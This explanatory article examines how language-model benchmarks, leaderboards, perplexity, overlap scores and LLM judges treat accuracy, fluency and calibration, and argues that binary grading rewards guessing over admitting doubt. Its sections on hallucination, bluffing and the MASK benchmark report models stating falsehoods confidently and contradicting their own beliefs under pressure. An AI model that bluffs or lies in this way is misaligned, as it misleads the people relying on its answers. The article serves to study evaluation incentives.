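# How Evaluation Metrics for Language Models Treat Calibration, Accuracy and Fluency

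## What calibration, accuracy and fluency mean

Developers, researchers and customers use scores called evaluation metrics to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some metrics measure accuracy, which is how many answers are correct, and some depend on fluency, which is how well the answers read. A smaller group measures calibration, which is how closely a model's expressed certainty matches how often it is right. In a language model, one of these properties is not a reliable sign of the others, though people readily treat it as one because the three often occur together in human experts.

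### From probabilities to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a long reply takes several hundred predictions. The model learns to make these predictions in pretraining, the first stage of training, when developers adjust it to give high probability to the tokens that came next in an enormous collection of writing.

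Nothing in pretraining labels a sentence as true or false. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the model sees only examples of fluent language. That is enough to learn spelling and grammar, which follow regular patterns. But an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear in the training text once or never. A pretrained model will still finish the sentence "She was born on" with a plausible date, because a date usually comes next. Developers train models further to correct such errors, with partial success.

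A benchmark measures how well a model does on a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the replies. A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark results and puts the details in a system card (some developers say "model card"), which is its report on the model's tests and risks.

### Accuracy, fluency, confidence, calibration

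Accuracy is the share of all questions, including any left unanswered, that a model answers correctly. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which they wrote for the testing company Artificial Analysis. On the company's leaderboard for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the most accurate model as of December 2026 is Claude Fable 5.2, at 79%. Its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the remaining 9% or so. Because accuracy treats wrong, partial and missing answers alike, it rewards guessing.

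Fluency is how natural, well-formed and persuasive a text is, whether or not it is true. Confidence is the probability a model gives, in any readable form, that its answer is correct.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and results. The standard illustration is a weather forecaster. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid started from American meteorologists, who by then routinely gave forecasts such as a 30% chance of rain in Denver. A single forecast like this can't be checked, since it will either rain or not, but one can take all the days with a 30% forecast and count how many were wet. If the long-run share is 30%, and the shares match at the other values too, the forecaster is well calibrated. If it rains on only half the days with a 70% forecast, the forecaster is overconfident about rain.

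Dawid valued the fact that this test needs only forecasts and outcomes, not a "true" probability of rain for any particular day. This also makes the test easy to apply to language models. An evaluator collects all the answers that a model gave with 70% confidence and checks whether about 70% of them are correct. The test applies to a record of many answers, so one wrong answer at 70% confidence is no evidence of bad calibration.

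### How the three come apart

The most familiar combination is an answer that is fluent but false. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund whose initials are not PGGB. All three answers were wrong but written in good, confident English. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination, meaning a plausible false statement presented as fact.

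The same researchers give an example of an accurate but overconfident model. They asked four models from the second half of 2025 the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly, against 37% to 49% for the others. The researchers then repeated the questions, telling the models that declining to answer would earn three quarters of the credit for a correct answer. Under that rule, answering makes sense only above 75% confidence. All four models, including Gemini 3 Pro, would have scored higher by declining every question, which means that fewer than three quarters of the answers they gave were correct. The instruction did have some effect, since the models declined more often as the researchers raised this threshold, but they still answered too often.

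A program can easily be calibrated without having any knowledge. If it picks at random among the four options of every exam question and reports 25% confidence each time, it will be right about a quarter of the time, so its confidence will match its accuracy. OpenAI gives the more natural example of a small model that is asked a question in Māori. If the model was trained on no Māori, it can answer "I don't know". A model trained on a little Māori has a harder task, because it must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. OpenAI adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

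### Calibration and discrimination

The random picker exposes a weakness in calibration that Dawid had already noted. Suppose it rains in a city on 30% of days over the long run. A forecaster who announces "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. This forecaster lacks discrimination. For a language model, discrimination is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

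Ranking forecasters by calibration alone can favor the less useful forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred of those forecasts comes true. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and about 0.5% to everyone else. On this one conclave the informed observer looks worse calibrated, because one of the five 10% forecasts came true, a rate of 20%, and none of the others did. This is partly due to the small sample, since five forecasts can't come true at a rate of exactly 10%. Over many conclaves, the informed observer might prove calibrated as well.

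Current models also show the opposite fault. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports tests in which models read evidence and estimated how likely a scientific hypothesis was to hold up. Two of the models ranked hypotheses fairly well. Given a random pair of one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the supported one the higher probability about 74% of the time and Claude Opus 5 about 75%, where chance would give 50%. But their probabilities were poor enough that, on an overall score for such forecasts, neither model did significantly better than a forecaster who always gave the base rate.

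Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If a forecaster's 90% answers come true 70% of the time, a user can read every "90%" as "70%", which was already a common suggestion for weather forecasts when Dawid wrote. Relabeling doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't add discrimination. The study of scientific evidence found a similar asymmetry in models that had extra training in giving good probabilities. Their calibration carried over to subjects outside that training, but their discrimination did not, because they lacked the knowledge needed to rank new hypotheses.

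Discrimination scores can also mislead. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulated confidence measure that depends only on how hard each question is and ignores the answer. It can do well on both calibration and discrimination because easy questions get more right answers. But a user with two conflicting answers to the same question would get the same confidence score for both.

### Four ways to show confidence

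All of this presupposes that one can read a model's confidence from somewhere. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a little-known person. There are four places to look:

- The word probabilities behind the answer. The model may have given "September" 90% or 9% before the software picked it. Most users never see these figures, and they reflect wording as well as fact, since "September 10" and "10 September" compete for the same probability.
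- A stated percentage, as in "September 10, and I am 60% sure." This is convenient, but the percentage is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people talk about their confidence, which is a different thing from how often they turn out right. In the tests on scientific evidence, models drew their percentages from only a handful of values.
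- A hedge, meaning wording that signals doubt, such as "I would guess September 10." It carries no number, and two readers may take it quite differently. Kalai and colleagues sort replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining, and leave the grading of hedges as a desirable extension.
- Abstention, a reply such as "I don't know." This is the coarsest signal. It suggests that confidence fell below some level without revealing the level. The share of questions that a model does answer is its coverage.

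Researchers can also estimate confidence without asking the model to state it, such as from how well its repeated answers agree or from its internal activity. These signals can differ in ways that calibration error doesn't measure. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated, behavioral and internal signals and found average calibration errors of about four percentage points for each, too close to tell apart. But the behavioral signal scored more than twice as high as stated confidence on a measure of discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The signals covered somewhat different sets of questions, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.

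### Error, overconfidence and lying

A chatbot's confident wrong answer is usually not a lie, though it may well feel like one to the person who gets it. An error is a false answer. A model is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy across many answers. If it attaches 70% confidence to each of a hundred answers and gets thirty wrong, it has made thirty errors but is not overconfident. Lying requires a speaker to state something that differs from what they believe.

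*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a work on the logic of lying, distinguishes between lying, being mistaken and bluffing. A liar asserts something while believing the opposite, even if the assertion happens to be true. A mistaken person asserts a falsehood and believes it, and a bluffer asserts something while uncertain whether it is true. Bluffing seems the closest human parallel to a model that supplies a birthday it has no grounds for. The model's word probabilities may be spread over the whole calendar, while its sentence names one date without qualification.

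Applying these ideas to a language model requires some account of what the model believes. *Truthful AI* (2021) defined an honest system as one that states only what it believes and a truthful system as one that states only what is true, but found it unclear whether the models of that time had beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as a practical substitute for its belief. It then tests the model on the same matter in a scenario that creates pressure to say something false, such as drafting a press statement, and counts a contradiction of the earlier answer as a lie.

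Among the models Ren and colleagues listed, which date from early 2025 or before, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Those rates are too old to describe the models of late 2026. One finding is more likely to last: models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs but tended to be somewhat less honest. The benchmark does not measure bluffing. When a model's neutral answers were inconsistent, as one would expect if it were guessing, Ren and colleagues recorded "no belief" and did not count a lie. A model can therefore get a good honesty score and still be very overconfident.

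### How the headline metric changed

OpenAI's 2019 results table for GPT-2 listed perplexity next to accuracy. Perplexity measures how much probability a model gave to the words that actually came next in a text, and lower is better. A model therefore scores worse if it gives nearly all the probability to a wrong word. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity from 99 to 8.6, while accuracy rose only from 59% to 63%. Kalai and colleagues explain that training a model to improve scores like perplexity tends to make its next-word probabilities calibrated.

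Exam benchmarks dropped that feature and graded only the final answer. MMLU-Pro has 12,000 graduate-level questions in 14 subjects. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, on which experts with doctorates score 65%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 96% on GPQA Diamond for the new model. Four of the five rivals in the table were within three points, so the exam no longer distinguished much between the best models.

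Preference scores come from voters who compare two responses without knowing which model wrote which. The wins and losses determine each model's rating under Elo, a system borrowed from chess. Fluency can directly affect the rating, as can anything else a voter likes.

When developers announce models, they now mostly emphasize how well the models complete tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI based its case for GPT-5.2, launched that December, on a benchmark of professional work in fields such as law and accounting. The GPT-6 Astra announcement opens with computer use, software engineering and professional work, and gives one line to an internal hallucination benchmark deep in its tables. The results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, from November 2026, consists almost entirely of tasks such as writing code, running business software and designing proteins, plus one Elo rating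 and one exam. It contains no figure for calibration.

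## How accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks in developers' tables, whether exams or work tasks, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, who examined this rule in *Nature* in 2026, call it binary grading.

Suppose a model's candidate answer has probability p of being correct. Accuracy scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or no answer, so the model scores p points on average if it answers and 0 if it declines. Answering therefore scores better on average whenever p is above zero.

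On a multiple-choice exam with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average. A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and declines the other 40 has an accuracy of 60%. A second model that knows the same 60 answers and picks at random on the rest gains about 10 more correct answers, so it scores about 70%. It also gives about 30 wrong answers, but these lower its accuracy no more than declining would have. A third model that knew 69 answers and declined the other 31 questions would probably rank below the guesser, despite knowing more and making no errors.

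Partial knowledge increases the expected gain from guessing. A model that can rule out two of the four options has an even chance of guessing correctly, so guessing earns it half a point more on average than declining to answer.

### Why declining never scores best

Many questions come without a list of options, so a blind guess may have only a tiny chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove in a short theorem, Observation 1, that abstaining still never has the highest expected score under binary grading, whatever the question and whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

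The proof assumes that at least one response other than an abstention would count as correct and that the number of plausible responses is finite. The test-taker can give each response a probability of being correct. Since at least one must be correct, these probabilities add up to 1 or more, and because there are finitely many of them, they can't all be zero. Giving a response with a nonzero probability earns more than 0 on average, while abstaining earns 0.

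An unknown person's birthday could fall on any of 365 dates, leaving out leap days. The most likely date has at least a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, so guessing it earns at least 0.0027 points on average, which is more than a model can get by saying it doesn't know.

The first assumption fails for questions where "unknown" is the right answer. One question in the Bias Benchmark for QA describes a Christian and a Muslim who both ran from the scene of a bombing, then asks which of them probably planted the bomb. A model earns the point by choosing the option that one can't tell. Observation 1 also identifies only which responses can score best. Whether a language model tends to give those responses depends on its training.

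### Two models on the same questions

Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models from 2025, which they tested on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's. It gave about 200 more right answers, but also about 2,400 more wrong ones. When the models chose to answer, o4-mini was right 21% of the time and GPT-5-mini 43%.

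A very small penalty for errors would reverse the ranking. If each wrong answer lost L points, then per hundred questions o4-mini would score 20.6 − 76.8L and GPT-5-mini would score 16.0 − 20.8L. The scores are equal when 56.0L = 4.6, or L is about 0.08, and any larger penalty puts GPT-5-mini first. A penalty of 0.08 takes off only about one point for every twelve errors, so a model would still gain on average by giving any answer with more than about an 8% chance of being right. With a penalty of a full point, o4-mini would score −56.2 and GPT-5-mini −4.8, so both would have scored higher, at zero, by declining every question.

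The accuracy ranking also poorly reflects what the two models know. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. It scored lower under ordinary grading because it declined questions, some of which it would have guessed correctly.

A developer who tries to reduce a model's errors runs into the same problem. Kalai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers were inconsistent. Its errors fell from 28% of all questions to 9%, but its accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%. The version with fewer errors would therefore look worse on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

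### How ten influential benchmarks grade

SimpleQA records unanswered questions separately, and its creators did not intend accuracy to be the main score. To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks featured on four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Stanford's HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while the SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam leaderboards each cover a single benchmark. Nine of the ten benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, though an admission of ignorance might still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

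MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams without an "I don't know" option. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model submits a patch, or change to the code, and the benchmark runs tests on it. A patch that fails the tests scores the same as a message saying the model couldn't find the fault. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of fields. It publishes a calibration error for each model, but its primary metric is accuracy, which gives no credit for declining to answer.

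Grading mistakes add to the advantage of guessing. Several of the ten benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, for example to decide whether 1.5 and 3/2 are the same answer. Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. A model that guesses wrongly may therefore still get credit, which it would almost never get for abstaining.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites an audit of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, that found errors in about 6.5% of its questions. When the key is wrong, a model gets the point for repeating the mistake but gets nothing if it declines to answer because none of the options looks right.

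Ten benchmarks are a small sample, determined mostly by the choice of leaderboards. HELM contains hundreds of evaluations, and some accept "I don't know" as an answer, including the bias benchmark with the bombing question. But the ones that do are not in the Capabilities ranking, which is listed first on HELM's site, and few leaderboard readers look further down.

### The tests of late 2026

Developers have since replaced some of the ten benchmarks. OpenAI's results table for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, still includes GPQA Diamond and HLE but omits MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Newer versions of SWE-bench are still in use. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents in June, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 solved 95.5% of SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% of the harder SWE-bench Pro. Both versions grade a patch by running tests on it, as the original did. HLE has a successor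 called HLE-Diamond.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it highlighted tests of multistep work such as Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific research (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). Scores on tests like these mostly reflect how much of the work a model completes. Some give credit for unfinished work, and OpenAI reports a "partial score" for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Partial credit is fairer to a model that gets halfway, but a model still gains nothing by stopping to report that it can't do the task unless the benchmark also deducts points for bad work.

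Recent disputes over safety refusals give some idea of how much declining to answer can lower a model's score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions under the company's protective policies, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top where testers accepted the substitute's answers, but dropped significantly where they counted refusals as failures or scored the two models separately. Testers can also exclude such tasks. When OpenAI claimed a lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, it noted that Fable's results excluded nine tasks that had used a substitute model. Refusing a dangerous request is different from admitting doubt, but a grader that credits only correct answers counts both as failures.

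A model can also rank very high while guessing often. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in a combined ranking of many tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was also second for accuracy on the factual questions of AA-Omniscience. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered 59% wrongly and abstained or gave partial answers on the rest.

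Accuracy scores still reward guessing when models answer nearly every question correctly, because a few lucky guesses can decide which one ranks higher. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-6 Astra missed only about eight questions, and its closest rival, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, missed only one or two more. Six blind guesses among four options would be enough, on average, to close that gap. Hard questions will also remain in ordinary use. OpenAI argues that accuracy can never reach 100%, however large the model or however good its search tools, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find.

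### Counting the best of several attempts

Some benchmarks let a model try each task several times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Ravikumar's example is HumanEval, a set of programming exercises from 2021 in which small automatic tests check whether the code works.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, ten attempts will include a success about 40% of the time. Failed attempts don't lower the pass@k score, but declining to answer gives up a chance to succeed, so pass@k strengthens the incentive to guess that binary grading already provides.

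Pass@k also favors varied guesses over consistent ones. On a four-option question, a model that picks at random four times has about a 68% chance of choosing the right option at least once. If it picks a different option each time, it will always include the right one, so it can score 100% by guessing alone. A model that repeats its best answer four times gains nothing from the extra attempts. This is one reason pass@k makes more sense for writing programs, where a model can't try every possible answer.

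Comparing a model's score on one attempt with its score on several can show whether its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. OpenAI reported both figures for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out a program's logic without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. Its actual score was much lower, so it must have failed repeatedly at some tasks while solving others fairly reliably. Someone using Sol would want to know in advance which tasks it was likely to keep failing, but a model earns no credit on either score for warning them.

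OpenAI's main table uses the single-attempt figures for SRE-Bench, but each score is the highest that the model reached at any effort setting. Counting a task only if every attempt succeeds would be stricter than pass@k. It would show which models are unreliable, but it would still give no credit for declining a task.

### Where wrong attempts are cheap

Accuracy is a fair measure when a wrong attempt does little harm and is easy to detect. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can have a model write ten patches, throw away nine that fail and keep the one that works. Pass@10 is the right measure for this programmer, and a model that declined to try would be less useful. The same is true of ExploitBench, where the model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, because a failed attack is easy to recognize and misleads nobody.

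The argument is weaker when the user cannot check the model's output. SWE-bench problems come with tests, but a person who reports a new bug may have no test that would reveal a bad patch. A failed attempt may then look just like a successful one until the software breaks. The problem is usually worse for factual questions, because someone who already had the correct answer would not need to ask.

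How much an error matters also depends on its subject. Kalai and colleagues compare inventing an acronym's meaning with inventing an elevator's capacity limit, which could get someone killed. No single penalty suits both errors. Binary grading in effect applies no penalty to either, which is roughly right for a quiz but plainly wrong for an elevator's capacity limit.

### Do developers build models to the score?

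A scoring rule can change models only if developers act on the scores. Kalai and colleagues write that "scores are effectively optimized throughout LLM development", including in the choice of training data and algorithms. They give no data to support this. Three of the four work or have worked at OpenAI and may well know it from experience, but an outsider can't check it. They do document that developers publish the scores. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, included results on GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench and HLE, and OpenAI has published results on many of the same tests. A company that advertises a score has a reason to raise it, but this doesn't show that it trained a model to do so.

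Scoring affects a model's behavior most clearly when a benchmark is also used for training. Ravikumar's example is GSM8K, a collection of math problems that researchers also use in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many responses and training reinforces those that earn a reward. A response with the right number earns a reward and one that declines to answer does not, so the grading rule directly shapes the model. Ravikumar cites experiments by Yin and colleagues in which training on GSM8K made models more likely to call software tools that were not available, even though the training problems involved no tools.

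There is less evidence for the other route, in which developers use benchmark scores to decide which version of a model to release. Ravikumar argues that MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K dominate the leaderboards and so determine what developers select for. That looks out of date, since none of the four appears in OpenAI's table of September 2026. Any such pressure now has to come from newer tests. OpenAI describes "targeted training for professional environments" in GPT-6 Astra, and much of what its headline tests measure is professional work. OpenAI may be training the model to do well on those tests, or it may be choosing both the training and the tests to match what business customers will pay for.

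There is also evidence that developers do not judge models by accuracy alone. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, although the newer model declined most SimpleQA questions and scored lower on accuracy. Ravikumar accepts that training models for honesty has narrowed the gap, and concludes that changing the benchmarks is necessary but not sufficient to close it. GPT-5-mini suggests that a developer can narrow the gap considerably without any change to the benchmarks. However, because the model declined so often, its accuracy was nearly six points lower than when it was told to guess on the same questions.

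## How fluency and preference scores treat doubt

Accuracy scores mostly ignore wording, so "September 10" and "possibly September 10" earn the same point. Other metrics depend on wording. Some compare a model's predictions or sentences with text that people wrote, and others record which of two answers a reader prefers. Expressing doubt can change these scores even when the facts stay the same.

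### Perplexity

To compute perplexity, the metric listed beside accuracy in GPT-2's results, an evaluator takes a text of N tokens and looks up the probability pᵢ that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Then:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Giving one token a very low probability can raise perplexity sharply. If the model gives 1/10 to nine tokens and one in a million to the tenth, its perplexity on those ten tokens is about 32.

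Suppose the next word after a certain phrase is "September" 70% of the time and "October" 30% of the time. A model that assigns those probabilities has a perplexity of about 1.8 on that word over the long run. A model that splits its probability evenly gets 2.0, and one that puts 99% on "September" gets about 4.0. The true split gives the lowest possible perplexity. The average logarithm in the formula is therefore a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the one actually believed.

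Pretraining minimizes the same average, and Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that this tends to produce calibrated models. Suppose a model gives too much total probability to the texts it rates as likely. Scaling those probabilities down slightly and the rest up would improve its score, so training should remove the excess if the model is flexible enough to make that adjustment.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text, even when the text is false. If seven in ten writers repeat a popular mistake, the model with the best perplexity gives the mistake a probability of 70%. Facts also take up few tokens. A long biography mentions its subject's birthday once, so a model can predict the biography very well overall even if it can't predict the date.

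Kalai and colleagues also show that calibrated word probabilities don't prevent false statements. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they prove under simplifying assumptions that a calibrated pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

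### Overlap with a reference

Overlap scores compare a model's text with a reference text that a person wrote. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the words and short phrases in the model's text also appear in the reference, with a deduction for texts that are too short. ROUGE, which comes from summarization, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the model's text. If the reference is "The committee approved the drug in March 1998," the false sentence "The committee rejected the drug in March 1998" repeats seven of its eight words. The true sentence "The panel gave the medicine its approval in March 1998" repeats only five, and "I don't know" repeats none. Adding "I think" to a perfect copy would lower its BLEU score slightly, because the reference doesn't contain those words.

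Graders of short factual answers have used similar methods, requiring an exact match or counting shared words. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that both methods miss many correct answers from language models. Comparison with a reference can also fail when a correct answer is less specific than the reference. For example, a model that is sure of the decade but unsure of the year might sensibly answer "the late 1990s" and get no credit when the reference is "1998".

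### From votes to ratings

A preference leaderboard replaces the reference with a reader's choice between two answers. Arena, a site formerly known as Chatbot Arena, turns millions of these blind votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe calculating model strengths with a logistic regression, which finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes. Arena reports them on a scale like Elo's, where two models with equal scores each win half the time and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

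This formula doesn't account for why an answer won. If a voter can't tell that a confident answer is false, an opposing model that responds that it doesn't know will probably lose because it has offered the voter less.

### Length, formatting and tone

Answers that are longer and more heavily formatted tend to win more votes. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time, introduced style control to correct for this. Li and colleagues added style terms to the regression:

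P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Here z is a difference in style between the two answers and γ is how strongly that difference affects votes. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives z = 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. z is calculated similarly for headers, bold text and lists. The strengths then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

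With style control on, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect. Li and colleagues caution that the analysis is observational. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning problem both longer and better, so controlling for length may remove some credit the answer deserved.

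In April 2025, Arena extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, using a Gemini model to sort responses into five classes from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the same win rate as a 100-point lead in rating. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped when the regression controlled for tone, and Claude 3.7 rose. Neutral responses, which Arena defined as calm, factual and straightforward, lost to every other tone except "negative". A carefully qualified answer would probably be classed as neutral, though Arena did not measure hedging.

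The evidence that a confident tone by itself wins votes is much weaker. Surge AI, a company that sells data labeled by people, describes a vote in which the winning answer wrongly claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer correctly pointed out that the sizes differ (the rectangular pan has nearly twice the area). Surge AI attributes the result to the wrong answer looking more confident. However, this is only one vote, the voter's motive is a guess, and Surge AI is a critic with a commercial interest in paid graders.

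Arena does not appear to correct for confidence. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* for July 2025 to October 2026 lists new corrections for two other biases, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the same developer as the earlier replies in a conversation. It lists none for confidence or hedging, but it is incomplete. Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists response length, formatting and loading time as the factors it controls for.

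Adding a count of hedges to the regression would be easy but might not help, because a hedge, unlike bold text, may indicate whether an answer is right. Removing the average effect of hedges on votes would treat a warranted "possibly" in a doubtful answer the same as an unwarranted one in a sound answer. To reward only warranted hedges, a leaderboard needs data on which answers are true.

### Checking the claims behind the votes

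In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that gives factuality a weight of 25% and votes the remaining 75%. Arena extracts the claims from a sample of responses, keeps those that can be checked on the web and has AI search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The response with the higher average probability wins the factuality comparison. Across more than two million claims, 87% of those in ordinary chats and 89% of those in chats with web search were true. Chat responses averaged about five checkable claims. If errors were independent, roughly half of responses with five claims would contain at least one false claim.

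Under the rules, when only one of two responses makes checkable claims, the two tie if the claims are true on the whole, and the response without checkable claims wins if they are false. The votes are supposed to stop models from exploiting this by avoiding such claims. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes a response with no claims as perfectly factual but "completely useless".

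Arena found only a weak positive correlation between factuality and votes, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. Voters were evidently responding largely to something else. The new ranking, which users have to switch on, still doesn't measure calibration, because it accounts for whether claims are true but not for how confidently a response makes them.

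### Language models as judges

Human votes are slow to collect, so researchers and developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge may compare an answer with a reference, score it on a scale or choose the better of two answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit. Judges that rely only on a reference can reject correct answers that the reference omits. Averaging several judges does not remove an error they share.

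*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarizes research reporting that LLM judges also favor answers in certain positions, prefer long answers more than people do, and give credit for fake references and rich formatting. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri linked this preference to perplexity. According to PromptLayer's summary of their work, judges tended to give higher marks to text they found more predictable, whether or not they had written it, which means rewarding fluency in a fairly literal sense.

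### The same answer with and without a hedge

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether LLM judges penalize answers that express doubt. It used 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot had given to factual questions and that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each answer, one with a phrase of confidence such as "I am confident that" and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure", and human annotators checked them. Five models then graded the original and both new versions. The models were given the reference answer, so the added phrase should not have affected the grade.

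For GPT-4's correct answers, each judge marked the following shares as correct:

| Judge | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

The smallest judge rejected more than half of the correct answers once they contained a hedge. Hedging generally affected larger judges less, but the share of correct answers accepted by GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of its day, still fell by 19 percentage points. GPT-4o also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged, 88.6% instead of 82.1%. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more answers of both kinds when they were hedged.

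A second test dropped the reference and asked the judges to pick the correct response from a pair. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when neither response had a hedge, 88.3% when only the correct one did, and 96.2% when only the wrong one did. For Llama-3-8B the figures were 77.0%, 46.8% and 94.1%. It is harder to call this a fault, because a judge that doesn't know the answer can reasonably take a hedge as a sign of error. That inference failed here because the researchers had added hedges to correct and wrong responses alike.

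Such a bias can reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons against the weaker one. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's responses only, it won 22.8%. Real models don't hedge every response, so the effect on a leaderboard would be smaller. Still, a developer who used this judge would have a clear reason to train a model to express less doubt.

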